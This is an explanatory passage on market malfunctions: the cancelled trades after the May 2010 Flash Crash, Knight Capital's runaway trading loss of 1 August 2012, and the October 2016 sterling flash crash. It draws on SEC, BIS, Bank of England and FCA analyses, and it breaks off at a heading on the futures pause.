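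Two differences between exchanges came under suspicion early on. One was the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE) system of "liquidity replenishment points". When a share's price moved far enough, the NYSE stopped matching orders automatically and held a slower, manual auction so that the market maker responsible for the share could look for more buyers. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Critics said that sellers who didn't want to wait sent their orders to those exchanges and used up the few buy orders there. Defenders said that the slowdown attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The regulators did not take a side in May 2010.

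The other suspected cause was a rule known as "self-help". US exchanges normally have to send an order to a competitor showing a better price, but self-help lets them ignore a competitor that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Shortly before 2:40, Nasdaq and a smaller exchange it owned invoked this rule against NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group as the NYSE. From then on, an order on either of the two exchanges could miss a better offer on Arca. NYSE Arca denied having had any problem that justified this.

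Self-help, the second theory, may have made the falls in share funds worse, but it can't have been enough by itself. Arca was the main exchange for almost all ETFs, so bond funds would also have lost access to its buyers, yet they escaped the severe falls. The NYSE's speed bumps are also a poor direct explanation, because most of the funds traded elsewhere. They could have contributed indirectly by making the prices of the shares the funds held less reliable.

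A more promising explanation is the way market makers price a fund. A firm that buys units of a share fund usually protects itself by selling the underlying shares or a future, so it needs reliable prices, sometimes for hundreds of companies at once. On 6 May those prices were moving wildly, and some were plainly wrong. Market makers in bond funds did not have this problem. The preliminary findings listed an inability to hedge as one possible cause of the funds' collapse, which is consistent with share funds being hit while bond funds stayed calm. Stop-loss orders from individual investors would also fit this pattern if they were concentrated in share funds, so comparing the two kinds of fund can't show how much each cause contributed.

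### The cancelled trades

By about 3 p.m., most securities were back at sensible prices because buyers had returned. People who had already sold could get their shares back only if the exchanges cancelled their trades, which the exchanges decided to do in some cases.

As the markets closed, the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed on a common standard for cancelling trades. They would cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the security's last price at or before 2:40. The cancellations affected 326 securities. Several options exchanges cancelled some options trades the next day.

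The exchanges were using existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, which did not specify the 60% threshold. In an event involving five or more securities, an exchange could not cancel trades less than 10% away from the market price, but it could choose a higher threshold. In a later order, the SEC (2010) said that the exchanges had chosen 60% by a process that was not clear or transparent to traders. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that agreeing on the percentage had delayed the announcement.

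In September the SEC approved new rules that removed much of this freedom. In an event involving 20 or more securities, exchanges would have to cancel trades at prices 30% or more away from the reference price. The table shows how four sellers of a $60 share would have fared under each standard if the price had later returned to $60.

| Sale price | Distance below $60 | Standard used on 6 May | Rules approved in September | Loss per share if the trade stands |
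|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 25% | Stands | Stands | $15 |
| $40 | 33% | Stands | Cancelled | $20 |
| $27 | 55% | Stands | Cancelled | $33 |
| $24 | 60% | Cancelled | Cancelled | $36 |

An investor who sold at 55% below the 2:40 price therefore had no claim under the May standard, and would have lost $33,000 on 1,000 shares. Someone who sold the same shares at $24, a worse price, would have got them back and lost nothing. The first investor's recovery window closed when the order executed, while the second's was still open when officials met at the end of the day. This shows that the length of the window can depend on what institutions are willing to undo.

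One argument for a high threshold is that cancelling a trade harms the other side, and a buyer who paid 30% less than the earlier price may have been one of the few people willing to buy at all. Fewer people would risk such purchases if exchanges routinely cancelled them. The SEC also noted that exchanges traditionally cancel a trade only when its price is so far from the market that both sides should have realised something was wrong. That reasoning applies well to a sale at one cent, but it is harder to see why it should apply at 60% below the earlier price and not at 55%, when most securities had fallen by less than 10% that afternoon.

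The exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand, FOW reported. Financial Advisor's *Herds and Bubbles* gives the example of an investor who owns a share priced at $40 and sets a stop-loss order at $30. If the price drops straight from $40 to $20, the order sells at $20. If this had happened on 6 May to a share priced at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges would have let the sale stand, even though it was 50% below the earlier price. The rules approved in September would have required them to cancel it. There seems to be no full count of such losses. Themis Trading's notes on Schapiro's speech give a hypothetical figure of $200 million, which is what investors would have lost on the $2 billion of stop-loss orders if they had sold at prices 10% too low on average.

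Share prices did not reflect all of the harm. A year later, the presenter of Marketplace (2011) told Schapiro about listeners whose stop-loss orders had sold their shares during the crash and who faced huge tax bills. Even a badly timed sale can produce a taxable profit if the shares cost much less years ago, and buying them back the same afternoon doesn't cancel the tax.

The new rules made it easier, but not always possible, for traders to predict which trades would be cancelled. In the largest events, exchanges could still choose the period under review and the reference price. One critic pointed out that the threshold for cancelling trades rose from 10% to 30% as more securities were involved, so a manipulator might push one more security into the event to protect profits made in the others.

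Four of the nine commenters on the proposal, including Knight Capital, wanted exchanges to correct the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it. In the earlier example, the firm that bought at $20 would pay more for its shares but would keep them, so it would not end the day owing 1,000 shares to somebody else. The SEC said it would keep looking at larger changes but did not want to delay the new rules in the meantime.

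## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, and five days later it sold a majority stake to the investors who rescued it.

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wanted to establish which rules Knight had broken, so the order covers the missing controls in much more detail than what Knight's staff saw and thought that morning. Press reports and a later insider account fill some of the gaps, but they are less reliable.

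### An old function and a reused flag

The fault was in a router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed parent orders to SMARS, which sent one or more child orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available there.

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which relies partly on second- or third-hand accounts from Knight insiders, market makers used it to keep an order open at a fixed price. Each time someone traded against the order, SMARS renewed it. A counter tracked how many shares had traded so that Power Peg would stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

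Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which left Power Peg unable to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody noticed. *The Knight Capital Disaster* adds that the change made Power Peg's automated tests fail and that engineers deleted the tests because nobody used the function any more, but the SEC's order does not mention this.

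The old code became dangerous in 2012, when the NYSE prepared the Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for individual investors' orders. The SEC approved the program on 3 July for a 1 August start, so Knight had four weeks to finish its preparations. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to the NYSE's trading rules that year, each of which could require trading firms to update their systems. Knight also had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day, because the exchange hoped to win back business from firms like Knight. The deadline may have made mistakes more likely, but the SEC did not examine this in its order.

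Each order that reached SMARS carried flags, yes-or-no settings that determined how the router handled it. For the new program, Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and they meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A server with the new code would then treat an order flagged "yes" as a retail program order, while a server with the old code would still use Power Peg.

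Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a different account, in which a member of staff ran a script meant to update every server. The script skipped one server that was down for maintenance and reported success. This is plausible, and it would explain why the technician had no reason to look again. But the same account says there were ten servers and values Knight's unwanted positions at $7.65 billion, when the SEC's figures add up to $6.65 billion, so its details call for some caution.

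### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

On 1 August, brokers sent Knight orders for the new program, with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares, and the router buys them 100 at a time. Let Q be the number of shares the customer wants and F the number bought so far. The router should keep sending child orders as long as

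Q − F > 0

After three purchases, F is 300, the difference is zero and the router stops. On the eighth server, Power Peg no longer had a working count, as if F were stuck at zero. It therefore still had 300 shares to buy no matter how many purchases it made.

Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. Every component except Power Peg was working roughly as its designers intended.

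On average, each of the 212 parent orders led to nearly 19,000 trades of about 100 shares, or almost 1.9 million shares. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks this way. IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* gives the firm's usual volume as about 725 million shares a day, so Knight was trading at nearly five times its normal pace on the faulty orders alone.

Knight ended up with unwanted shares in stocks its customers had wanted to buy, and with short positions in stocks they had wanted to sell, which meant it would have to buy those shares later. By the end it had net long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74.

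### The warnings and the failed fix

The table combines the SEC's findings with an analysis of NYSE trading volume from *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). The volume figures cover all stocks on the exchange and are relative to the average of the previous seven days.

| Eastern time | Event | NYSE volume |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts sending staff e-mails about an error in SMARS | |
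| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server begins sending unwanted orders | 12% above average in the first minute |
| Within minutes | Senior Knight staff see large positions building up, and the NYSE contacts Knight | 116% above average by the third minute |
| Time unknown | Knight removes the new code from the seven correct servers | |
| 9:58 | | Peaks at about six times the average |
| About 10:15 | The unwanted orders have stopped | Close to the average |

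The first warnings came 89 minutes before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for trading before 9:30, and these also reached the server with the old code. They did not cause the runaway trading, but they led another Knight system to send 97 e-mails to a group of staff before the open. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Nobody acted on the e-mails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The wording may not have helped, since anyone who remembered Power Peg knew that Knight had stopped using it years before and could have found the word "disabled" reassuring. Staff also did not use the e-mails after the market opened, when the messages would have led them to the right router and function.

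Engineer John Allspaw's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), a critique of the SEC's order, warns against making too much of the 97 e-mails. Once we know which messages mattered, any failure looks as if somebody ignored obvious warnings. Engineers constantly receive automated messages that mean nothing, and the SEC did not explain why Knight used e-mail for this one or who was on the list. This is a good reason not to blame the recipients, but it also means that Knight's system had detected the fault and had no reliable way to get anyone to look at it.

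When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions after trades had happened. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when volume was high.

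According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, staff first suspected the firm's trading algorithms and shut off the new and experimental ones. They left the retail program running because it had seemed to work in testing. They later used the logs to trace the problem to SMARS, and decided to restore the router's previous version, hoping to continue trading on software they trusted.

The SEC confirms that Knight made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which triggered Power Peg in the old version of the code. If SMARS divided the orders evenly among its servers, the share of flagged orders reaching the faulty code rose from one in eight to all of them.

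Knight's engineers understandably went back to the old version, as engineers commonly do when something breaks just after a software update. Kitchen Soap asks whether anyone should find this surprising. But the old version had been safe only because no orders used the flag, and incoming orders still used it after Knight restored the old code. If Knight had stopped accepting orders for the retail program, the remaining server would have had no new orders to mishandle, although it would probably have continued working on the ones it already had.

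Neither the SEC nor the press reported when the removal took place. The peak in volume at 9:58 would fit a removal shortly before, and the sharp drop afterwards suggests that Knight may have stopped much of the flow before 10:15. But the volume figures include everyone else's trading, and other traders' computers may have traded in response to the activity.

### Why nobody disconnected the router

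The failure was more in diagnosing the problem and deciding how to respond than in detecting it. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees and NYSE officials saw the erratic orders in the first minutes of trading and sent alarmed messages to Knight managers. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the NYSE had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open.

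People outside Knight found the delay hard to understand. Several market insiders told reporters that executives at trading firms typically have a simple command that halts trading at once. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, said that even a delay of a minute or two would have been surprising, calling that "an eternity" on these time scales. At the time, Knight had given no explanation, even to its own staff. Advanced Trading's *Was Knight's Disaster Caused By Lack of an Off Switch?* raised the possibility of confusion over who had authority, or too few people watching the machines. According to Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had knee surgery the day before and came back to work that Wednesday to find the market in chaos. It is unclear whether his absence made any difference.

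*The Knight Capital Disaster* says that Knight had a kill switch for its trading operations and used it at 10:15, so the popular explanation that there was no off switch is probably too simple. The SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure for halting its SMARS router when it misbehaved, and for not telling its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff had to work out both the cause and what they were authorized to do while the router was still trading.

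Knight handled about 10% of US share trading, so disconnecting everything would have been a big step. The SMARS router accounted for only about 1% of US share trading, so stopping it alone would have interrupted perhaps a tenth of Knight's business. But staff could choose that smaller step only once they knew SMARS was responsible. Until then, they had to either keep investigating or shut down much or all of the firm on incomplete information.

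Judging by Knight's accounts, that choice was lopsided. The firm's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 was $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day. During the malfunction, Knight lost that much every 27 seconds on average. Closing the whole firm for a day over a false alarm would also have annoyed customers, but it would have taken many such days for Knight to lose as much as it did that morning.

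Nobody at Knight knew the rate of loss at 9:35. Allspaw (2019) argues that critics judge decisions about whether to stop trading by how they turn out, and compares Knight with the NYSE, which deliberately stopped trading for more than three hours in July 2015 after discovering a fault. Allspaw and three colleagues praised the halt as a "sacrifice decision", in which an organisation accepts a definite loss to avoid a worse one. The New York Times declined their article and published one that called the halt unnecessary. Staff who expect such criticism have a reason to hesitate. A rule written in advance, such as one requiring a shutdown when unexplained positions pass a certain size, can help because staff don't have to make the decision themselves.

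### How fast the damage grew

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, and much of the press coverage uses this figure. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives a later total of $461.1 million, including $457.6 million in trading losses. The calculations below use $460 million and 45 minutes.

| Quantity | Total | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 1,480 a second |
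| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 a second |
| Net positions, long and short | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million a second |
| Loss | $460 million | $10.2 million a minute |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total positions in the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate at which positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds. By the end, the positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

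The estimate that Knight lost $10 million a minute is less reliable than the estimate of how fast it built up positions. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) helped to popularise the loss figure. SMARS was accumulating positions, and Knight appears to have realised much of the loss only when it closed them. Its purchases had pushed prices up, and it then had to sell at lower prices. The reverse happened with its short positions.

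Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose by about 4% during the malfunction, and those in which it built large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to revert, and large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. Even if Knight had made all its trades at the worst prices and then reversed them at the original ones, a 4% move on $6.65 billion would have cost about $270 million, well short of the actual loss. The average may understate the moves in the stocks Knight traded most. Some of the remaining loss may also have come from shares it bought and sold within the 45 minutes, or from the discount at which it sold its positions afterwards.

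Volume was much higher towards 10:00 than in the first minutes, so the loss probably grew more slowly at first and much faster later, rather than by a steady $10 million a minute. The averages therefore understate the cost of the failed fix and the value of an early stop.

### Knight's recovery window

Dividing the distance to danger by the rate of change, as engineers do for chemical plants, gives a rough estimate of how long Knight could have survived. It is hard to decide how much loss counts as dangerous. The amounts below come from Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its report for the quarter ending 30 June, a month before the failure.

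| Resource | Amount | Time to lose it at $10.2 million a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Capital above the legal minimum in its two main US brokerage subsidiaries | $270 million | 26 minutes |
| Cash | $365 million | 36 minutes |
| Equity, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets | $1,064 million | 104 minutes |
| Total equity | $1,497 million | 146 minutes |

Knight stopped well before the loss used up its equity, and it still had about $1 billion more in assets than in debts. But its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded in Knight Capital Group's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* that there was "substantial doubt" about whether the firm could stay in business. Equity includes assets that a firm cannot sell quickly, and a broker needs ready money and the trust of the firms it trades with. Knight had also bought $3.5 billion of shares, nearly ten times its cash, and had to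 finance them until it could sell them. It reported liquidity pressures, fewer customer orders and a loss of confidence among its trading partners.

The first two rows are therefore the better guide, and they suggest that Knight could have survived without outside money if it had stopped the router within about 25 to 35 minutes. The loss built up more slowly at first, which would lengthen this window, but Knight also had to finance its positions, which would shorten it. The estimate is also rough because the accounts were a month old and Knight had an unused credit line of $200 million.

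Knight told investors that its regulated subsidiaries had met their capital requirements at all times, but the SEC later found "significant net capital problems". Both could be correct if the parent company moved money into the brokerage in time to prevent a breach, but neither document contains enough detail to confirm this.

The time Knight had to respond depends on which warning is counted. Knight took about 45 minutes after the 9:30 open to stop the router, which was probably too long for the firm to survive on its own. But the e-mails had begun 89 minutes before the open, when the unwanted trades had not yet cost anything. Chemical engineers recommend allowing process operators 20 to 30 minutes to respond, and an operator who needed that long could have dealt with the fault well before the open.

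### The trades that stood

After the orders stopped, Knight could undo the damage only if the exchanges cancelled the trades. The NYSE examined trading in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and then rose above $14. Trades in larger companies stood, although Harley-Davidson had fallen 12% and Abercrombie & Fitch had risen 9%.

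The rules adopted after the Flash Crash predictably made most of Knight's trades ineligible for cancellation, since few were as much as 30% from the reference price. The SEC found that 75 stocks moved by more than 5% while Knight accounted for more than a fifth of their trading volume. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the volume. Most of these moves would still have fallen short of the 30% threshold.

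Knight asked the SEC for relief and did not get it, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). Joyce said that this was an error by any definition and that he would have liked more flexibility. Knight had some reason to hope for flexibility. Bloomberg reported, in an article quoted by It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012), that officials had voided Knight's trades about ten years earlier after it mistakenly sold a million of its own shares.

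SEC chairman Mary Schapiro defended the refusal to cancel all the trades in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, saying she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from one firm's technology mistakes. Knight's counterparties had traded at prices Knight had offered, and cancelling everything would have reduced other firms' incentive to check their software. The rules let the counterparties keep most of the money. INSEAD Knowledge compared the event to a computer upgrade that takes money from your bank account and gives it to strangers.

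The automatic trading pauses introduced after 2010 also did little. Daily Maverick (2012) reported that they had stopped trading in just five stocks. Schapiro said in a statement summarised by CMS's *SEC* (2012) that the pauses had helped to limit the event's impact, and they may have done so in those five. But the pauses were originally designed to respond only to sharp moves within five minutes, so a share could rise a long way over 45 minutes without triggering one. A pause in one stock also could not correct SMARS, which did not track what it had already bought and could have continued when trading resumed.

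### The rescue and the merger

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that by Friday 3 August, Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the unwanted positions at a discount. The sale freed up Knight's capital but meant accepting the loss. On Monday 6 August, Knight raised $400 million from a group led by the investment bank Jefferies that included the private equity firm Blackstone, the broker TD Ameritrade and the trading firm Getco. Companies normally need shareholder approval to sell such a large stake, but the NYSE waived this rule after Knight said its survival was at stake.

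The investors received preferred stock that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares, at $1.50 each. Knight had about 98 million ordinary shares at the time, so conversion would leave the existing owners with about 27% of the company. Knight's share price had fallen from $10.33 on the Tuesday before the failure to $2.58 at Thursday's close. That cut the firm's market value by about $760 million, far more than the trading loss. Stock market investors were evidently also pricing in the risk of bankruptcy, the cost of a rescue and the loss of future business.

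Some of that business was slow to return. E-Trade and the fund company Vanguard temporarily stopped sending orders to Knight. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that volume was down in August even excluding the day of the failure, and that high-frequency traders especially were staying away. Knight combined with Getco on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings, which the trading firm Virtu Financial bought in 2017.

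The rescue kept the company open, so the recovery window was still open after 10:15 for its customers and most of its roughly 1,400 employees. The shareholders did not get their money back, and their share of the company shrank permanently.

Three months after the merger, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the market access rule. During the malfunction, Knight had lost that much in a little over a minute on average.

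### Was speed to blame?

Many people saw Knight's failure as the result of trading that had become too fast for humans. Niederauer said market participants were learning that speed is not always better. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman described such disruptions as a natural consequence of how the stock trading industry had changed in the previous decade. Participants quoted in Markets Media's *Trading sector parses Knight breakdown* were more careful, and thought speed might not have caused the problem but had made it worse once it started.

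Knight made its decisive mistakes slowly, and a firm with much slower computers could have made all of them. It left unused code on its servers for nine years and did not retest that code in the seven years after moving the counter. Nobody noticed the incomplete installation for several days, and the 89 minutes of e-mails followed.

The SEC focused on controls that Knight should already have had. The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders. It also did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in, which would have shown one customer order turning into thousands. Its price cap blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best available price, but did not apply to orders that arrived before the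 open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rule. The staff mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks continued to use test data after a weekend exercise, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

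Kitchen Soap mainly objects that findings like these do not explain the accident. Words such as "adequate" and "reasonably designed" are easy to apply after a disaster, and Knight's managers presumably thought their controls were adequate, or they would have changed them. To prevent the next failure, we would need to know why they were so confident. A second technician might also have missed the eighth server. The critique quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who said that NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining the Space Shuttle's software and that her committee still found gaps that worried it.

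This argument is persuasive about the deployment check and the people involved, but less so about automatic limits. The SEC rule requiring those limits was already in force before the loss, and a position limit does not depend on anyone foreseeing the fault. It would have worked the same way if the cause had been a mistyped number or a bug in the new code.

Once the market had opened, Knight's loss depended heavily on how quickly it stopped trading. The next table uses the average rates to estimate the loss at earlier stopping times, on the assumption that Knight would have lost the same proportion of its positions, about 7%.

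| When the orders stop | Net positions | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| When the account passes $2 million | $2 million | $140,000 |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 20 minutes | $3 billion | $204 million |
| After 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The estimated losses for early stops are probably too high, because trading started more slowly and small positions cost less to sell. Even so, a well-trained team that diagnosed the fault and shut down the router within five minutes might have lost tens of millions of dollars. That would have been a large loss for a firm with a quarterly profit of $3 million, but Knight would almost certainly have survived it. An automatic stop linked to the account's existing limit would have acted within about the first second, giving staff all morning to find the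 missing update.

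## The sterling flash crash of 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in around 40 seconds. It regained most of the loss within the next ten minutes. Investigators traced Knight Capital's loss to old code on one server, but nobody has publicly identified what started the fall in sterling.

A working group at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, carried out the main official investigation. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), attributes the crash to a combination of factors, especially the time of day and automatic selling in response to the fall itself. Economists at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, have since looked more closely at why there were so few buyers.

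### A market without a central exchange

Every order for the E-mini goes into a single exchange's order book, but the pound trades in many places. Banks and trading firms post orders on competing electronic platforms. Companies and investors often ask a dealer, usually a large bank, for a price and then trade with it privately, or "over the counter", so two customers can get different prices at the same moment. In a "spot" trade, people exchange currencies immediately. CME also runs an exchange for sterling futures.

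*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the FCA, points out that currency dealers have no duty to offer prices. A dealer who buys £10 million from a customer normally sells it to another dealer almost at once and keeps a small margin. If the other dealers stop buying, the first one is left holding pounds that are losing value. The easiest way to avoid that risk is to offer a very low price, or none.

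Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, said in the speech *Keeping up with fast markets* that banks had also become less willing to hold currency for long. Smaller firms with fast software could trade more cheaply, so many banks had become go-betweens that passed risk on. This probably left fewer firms ready to hold a large quantity of pounds through a few minutes of market stress. But Salmon also noted that fast markets had held up well in the 2008 financial crisis, while markets that relied on banks to hold risk did badly.

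Nobody could halt sterling trading on every venue. CME could pause its futures, but dealers and spot platforms would keep trading. In *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), the FCA said that new European rules would require more rigorous testing of trading algorithms but did not cover spot currency trading.

### From $1.26 to the low

The best public record of the crash comes from Thomson Reuters' trading platform, which normally handles 5% to 10% of spot trading between the pound and the dollar. The table combines two sources: the analysis of the platform's order book in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, by Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, and figures from the BIS report, as reproduced in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*.

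| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:06–00:07 | The order book holds about £60 million of orders near the current price of $1.26 |
| 00:07:03–00:07:11 | £252 million changes hands, mostly in sales to waiting buyers, and the price falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:14 | The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices begins to widen |
| 00:07:15 | The pound is down 1.8%, and an automatic pause stops trading in CME's sterling futures |
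| 00:07:17 | Almost no orders to buy are left |
| About 00:07:40 | The pound reaches its low, about 9% down |
| Shortly after 00:09 | Buy orders, which had briefly returned, disappear again |
| About 00:09:30 | The order book starts to deepen, some 150 seconds after the first sharp fall |
| About 00:18 | The pound has regained most of the loss |

Trading was orderly for the first few seconds. Traders exchanged more than four times the quantity of orders waiting near the market price a minute earlier, yet the price fell by only 0.8% and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices hardly changed. Buyers must have kept adding new orders as sellers used up the old ones.

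In *Anatomy of flash events*, Sinclair (2019) put this orderly phase at 15 seconds and called that "a long time". Thousands of trades can take place in 15 seconds, and software with a live price feed could have detected the fall and traded on it, but a person would have had time to do little more than notice it. Sinclair estimated that the next phase, in which the market barely functioned, lasted another 30 seconds. In a flash crash of the yen in 2019, the same two phases lasted six minutes and three minutes.

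Once the buyers had gone, even a small sale could move the price a long way, and Noss and colleagues found large gaps between the prices of successive trades. After the price began to rise again, buy orders came and went for nearly two more minutes, and liquidity took hours to recover fully.

The crash happened during a G20 meeting in Washington, and Salmon said that the Bank of England's governors quickly asked its London dealing desk for an explanation. The desk had no faulty program to switch off and no way to halt the market. Buyers probably returned because the pound looked cheap. Salmon argued that a sharp fall without bad news to justify it lets anyone who buys in time make a profit.

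Published accounts of the crash put its length at between 40 seconds and 21 minutes, mostly because they measure different things. The 40-second figure covers only the fall to the low on one platform. Barnes, in *FX*, uses Bloomberg prices, which fell from $1.2609 at 00:06 to $1.1840 at 00:09, so the same fall appears to take about three minutes. The FCA's 21-minute figure includes most of the recovery.

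### Was there enough selling to explain the fall?

Bank of England economists tested whether the selling they could observe was heavy enough to account for the fall. They used past trading to estimate how far the pound usually moves against the dollar when sell orders exceed buy orders by a given amount. Their method allows for the common practice of splitting a large order into many small ones. They then applied the estimate to the orders from the night of the crash.

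The model predicted a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on the parameters. Starting from $1.26, that would have taken the pound to between $1.247 and $1.224. The pound actually fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, to about $1.237, which is within the predicted range. The full fall of about 9% was roughly three times the largest prediction.

The selling can therefore explain only the first part of the crash. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), the longer working paper, describes the early sales as individually small but large in total. One seller using an execution program could have produced this pattern, as could many sellers acting at the same time.

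The model uses the normal relationship between orders and prices, so it assumes roughly the normal supply of buyers. Its failure after the first 15 seconds is good evidence that this supply had largely disappeared, but doesn't show why. The data also come from a single platform, so the model would have predicted too small a fall if selling had increased more on other platforms.

### What the dealers did

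The FCA study covers a different part of the market, mostly forwards, which are private agreements to exchange currencies on a later date at a price set in advance. Firms had to report these trades to regulators, and the reports cover an estimated 90% of trading in sterling-dollar derivatives. Schroeder and colleagues compared the 21 minutes from 00:07 with the rest of the period from five weekdays before the crash to five weekdays after it.

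| | Normal times | The 21 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of dealers' purchases per second | £37 million | £0.24 million |
| Number of dealers' purchases per second | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Cost of buying £1 million from a dealer and selling it back | £54 | £3,211 |
| Trades between two dealers, as a share of all volume | 61% | 2% |
| Trades involving other financial firms, as a share of all volume | 35% | 98% |

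Dealers bought less than 1% of their usual amount, although they made almost as many purchases as before. The average purchase (the first row divided by the second) fell from about £24 million in normal times to £170,000 during the crash. Most dealers seem to have kept making small trades but refused large ones. A company exchanging a few thousand pounds might have found a dealer at a bad price, but a fund selling £50 million would have struggled.

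The FCA said other financial firms, such as hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders, "stepped in" to buy. They made more than six times as many purchases per second as usual, at low prices. But the value of those purchases fell by about two-thirds, so their share of the market rose to 98% mainly because the dealers had almost all left the market. More than half of all volume was between these firms and non-financial customers, mostly companies and private individuals, who sold more than they bought.

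The figure of less than 1% probably overstates how sharply dealers reacted to the crash. Normal volume is an average over whole days, including London's busy hours, so dealers would have traded less than this just after midnight even without a crash. The study also averages over 21 minutes, but the price reached its low in the first minute, so the averages mostly describe the aftermath. They can't show whether dealers left before the steepest part of the fall or because of it.

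Schroeder and colleagues tested three explanations for the dealers' behaviour. The first was "toxic" order flow, the risk of trading with better-informed customers, which some economists blamed for the 2010 crash. The study found the opposite, that dealers' own trades contained the most information about later prices. It estimated that a £1 million trade by a dealer moved the price by 0.11%, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been zero or in the other direction. This evidence is too weak to rule out toxicity.

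The second explanation, that dealers risked holding pounds nobody else would take, is more convincing. Dealers normally traded two and a half times as much with each other as with customers, so they could easily pass on what they had bought. During the crash, they could pass on only 31% of their customers' trades.

The study's statistical test, modelled on the one that Kirilenko and colleagues ran on the E-mini, adds little to this. Four of the 21 relationships between dealers' holdings and recent price changes shifted noticeably during the crash, compared with about two expected by chance. In the journal version, Schroeder, Lepone and colleagues (2020) say only that the collapse of trading between dealers may explain their withdrawal. This explanation is partly circular, because the dealers who stopped buying from one another were the ones whose withdrawal needs explaining. It describes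 how a withdrawal can spread, but not who withdrew first or why.

The third explanation is that trouble passed back and forth between the spot and derivatives markets. Dealers price forwards from the spot market, so when spot prices become unreliable, they charge more or stop trading. Spot traders then find it harder to protect themselves with forwards and become more cautious too. The FCA estimated that this loop made the spot market's liquidity shortage 12% worse than it would otherwise have been, which leaves most of the shortage unexplained.

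### Did the futures pause make things worse?

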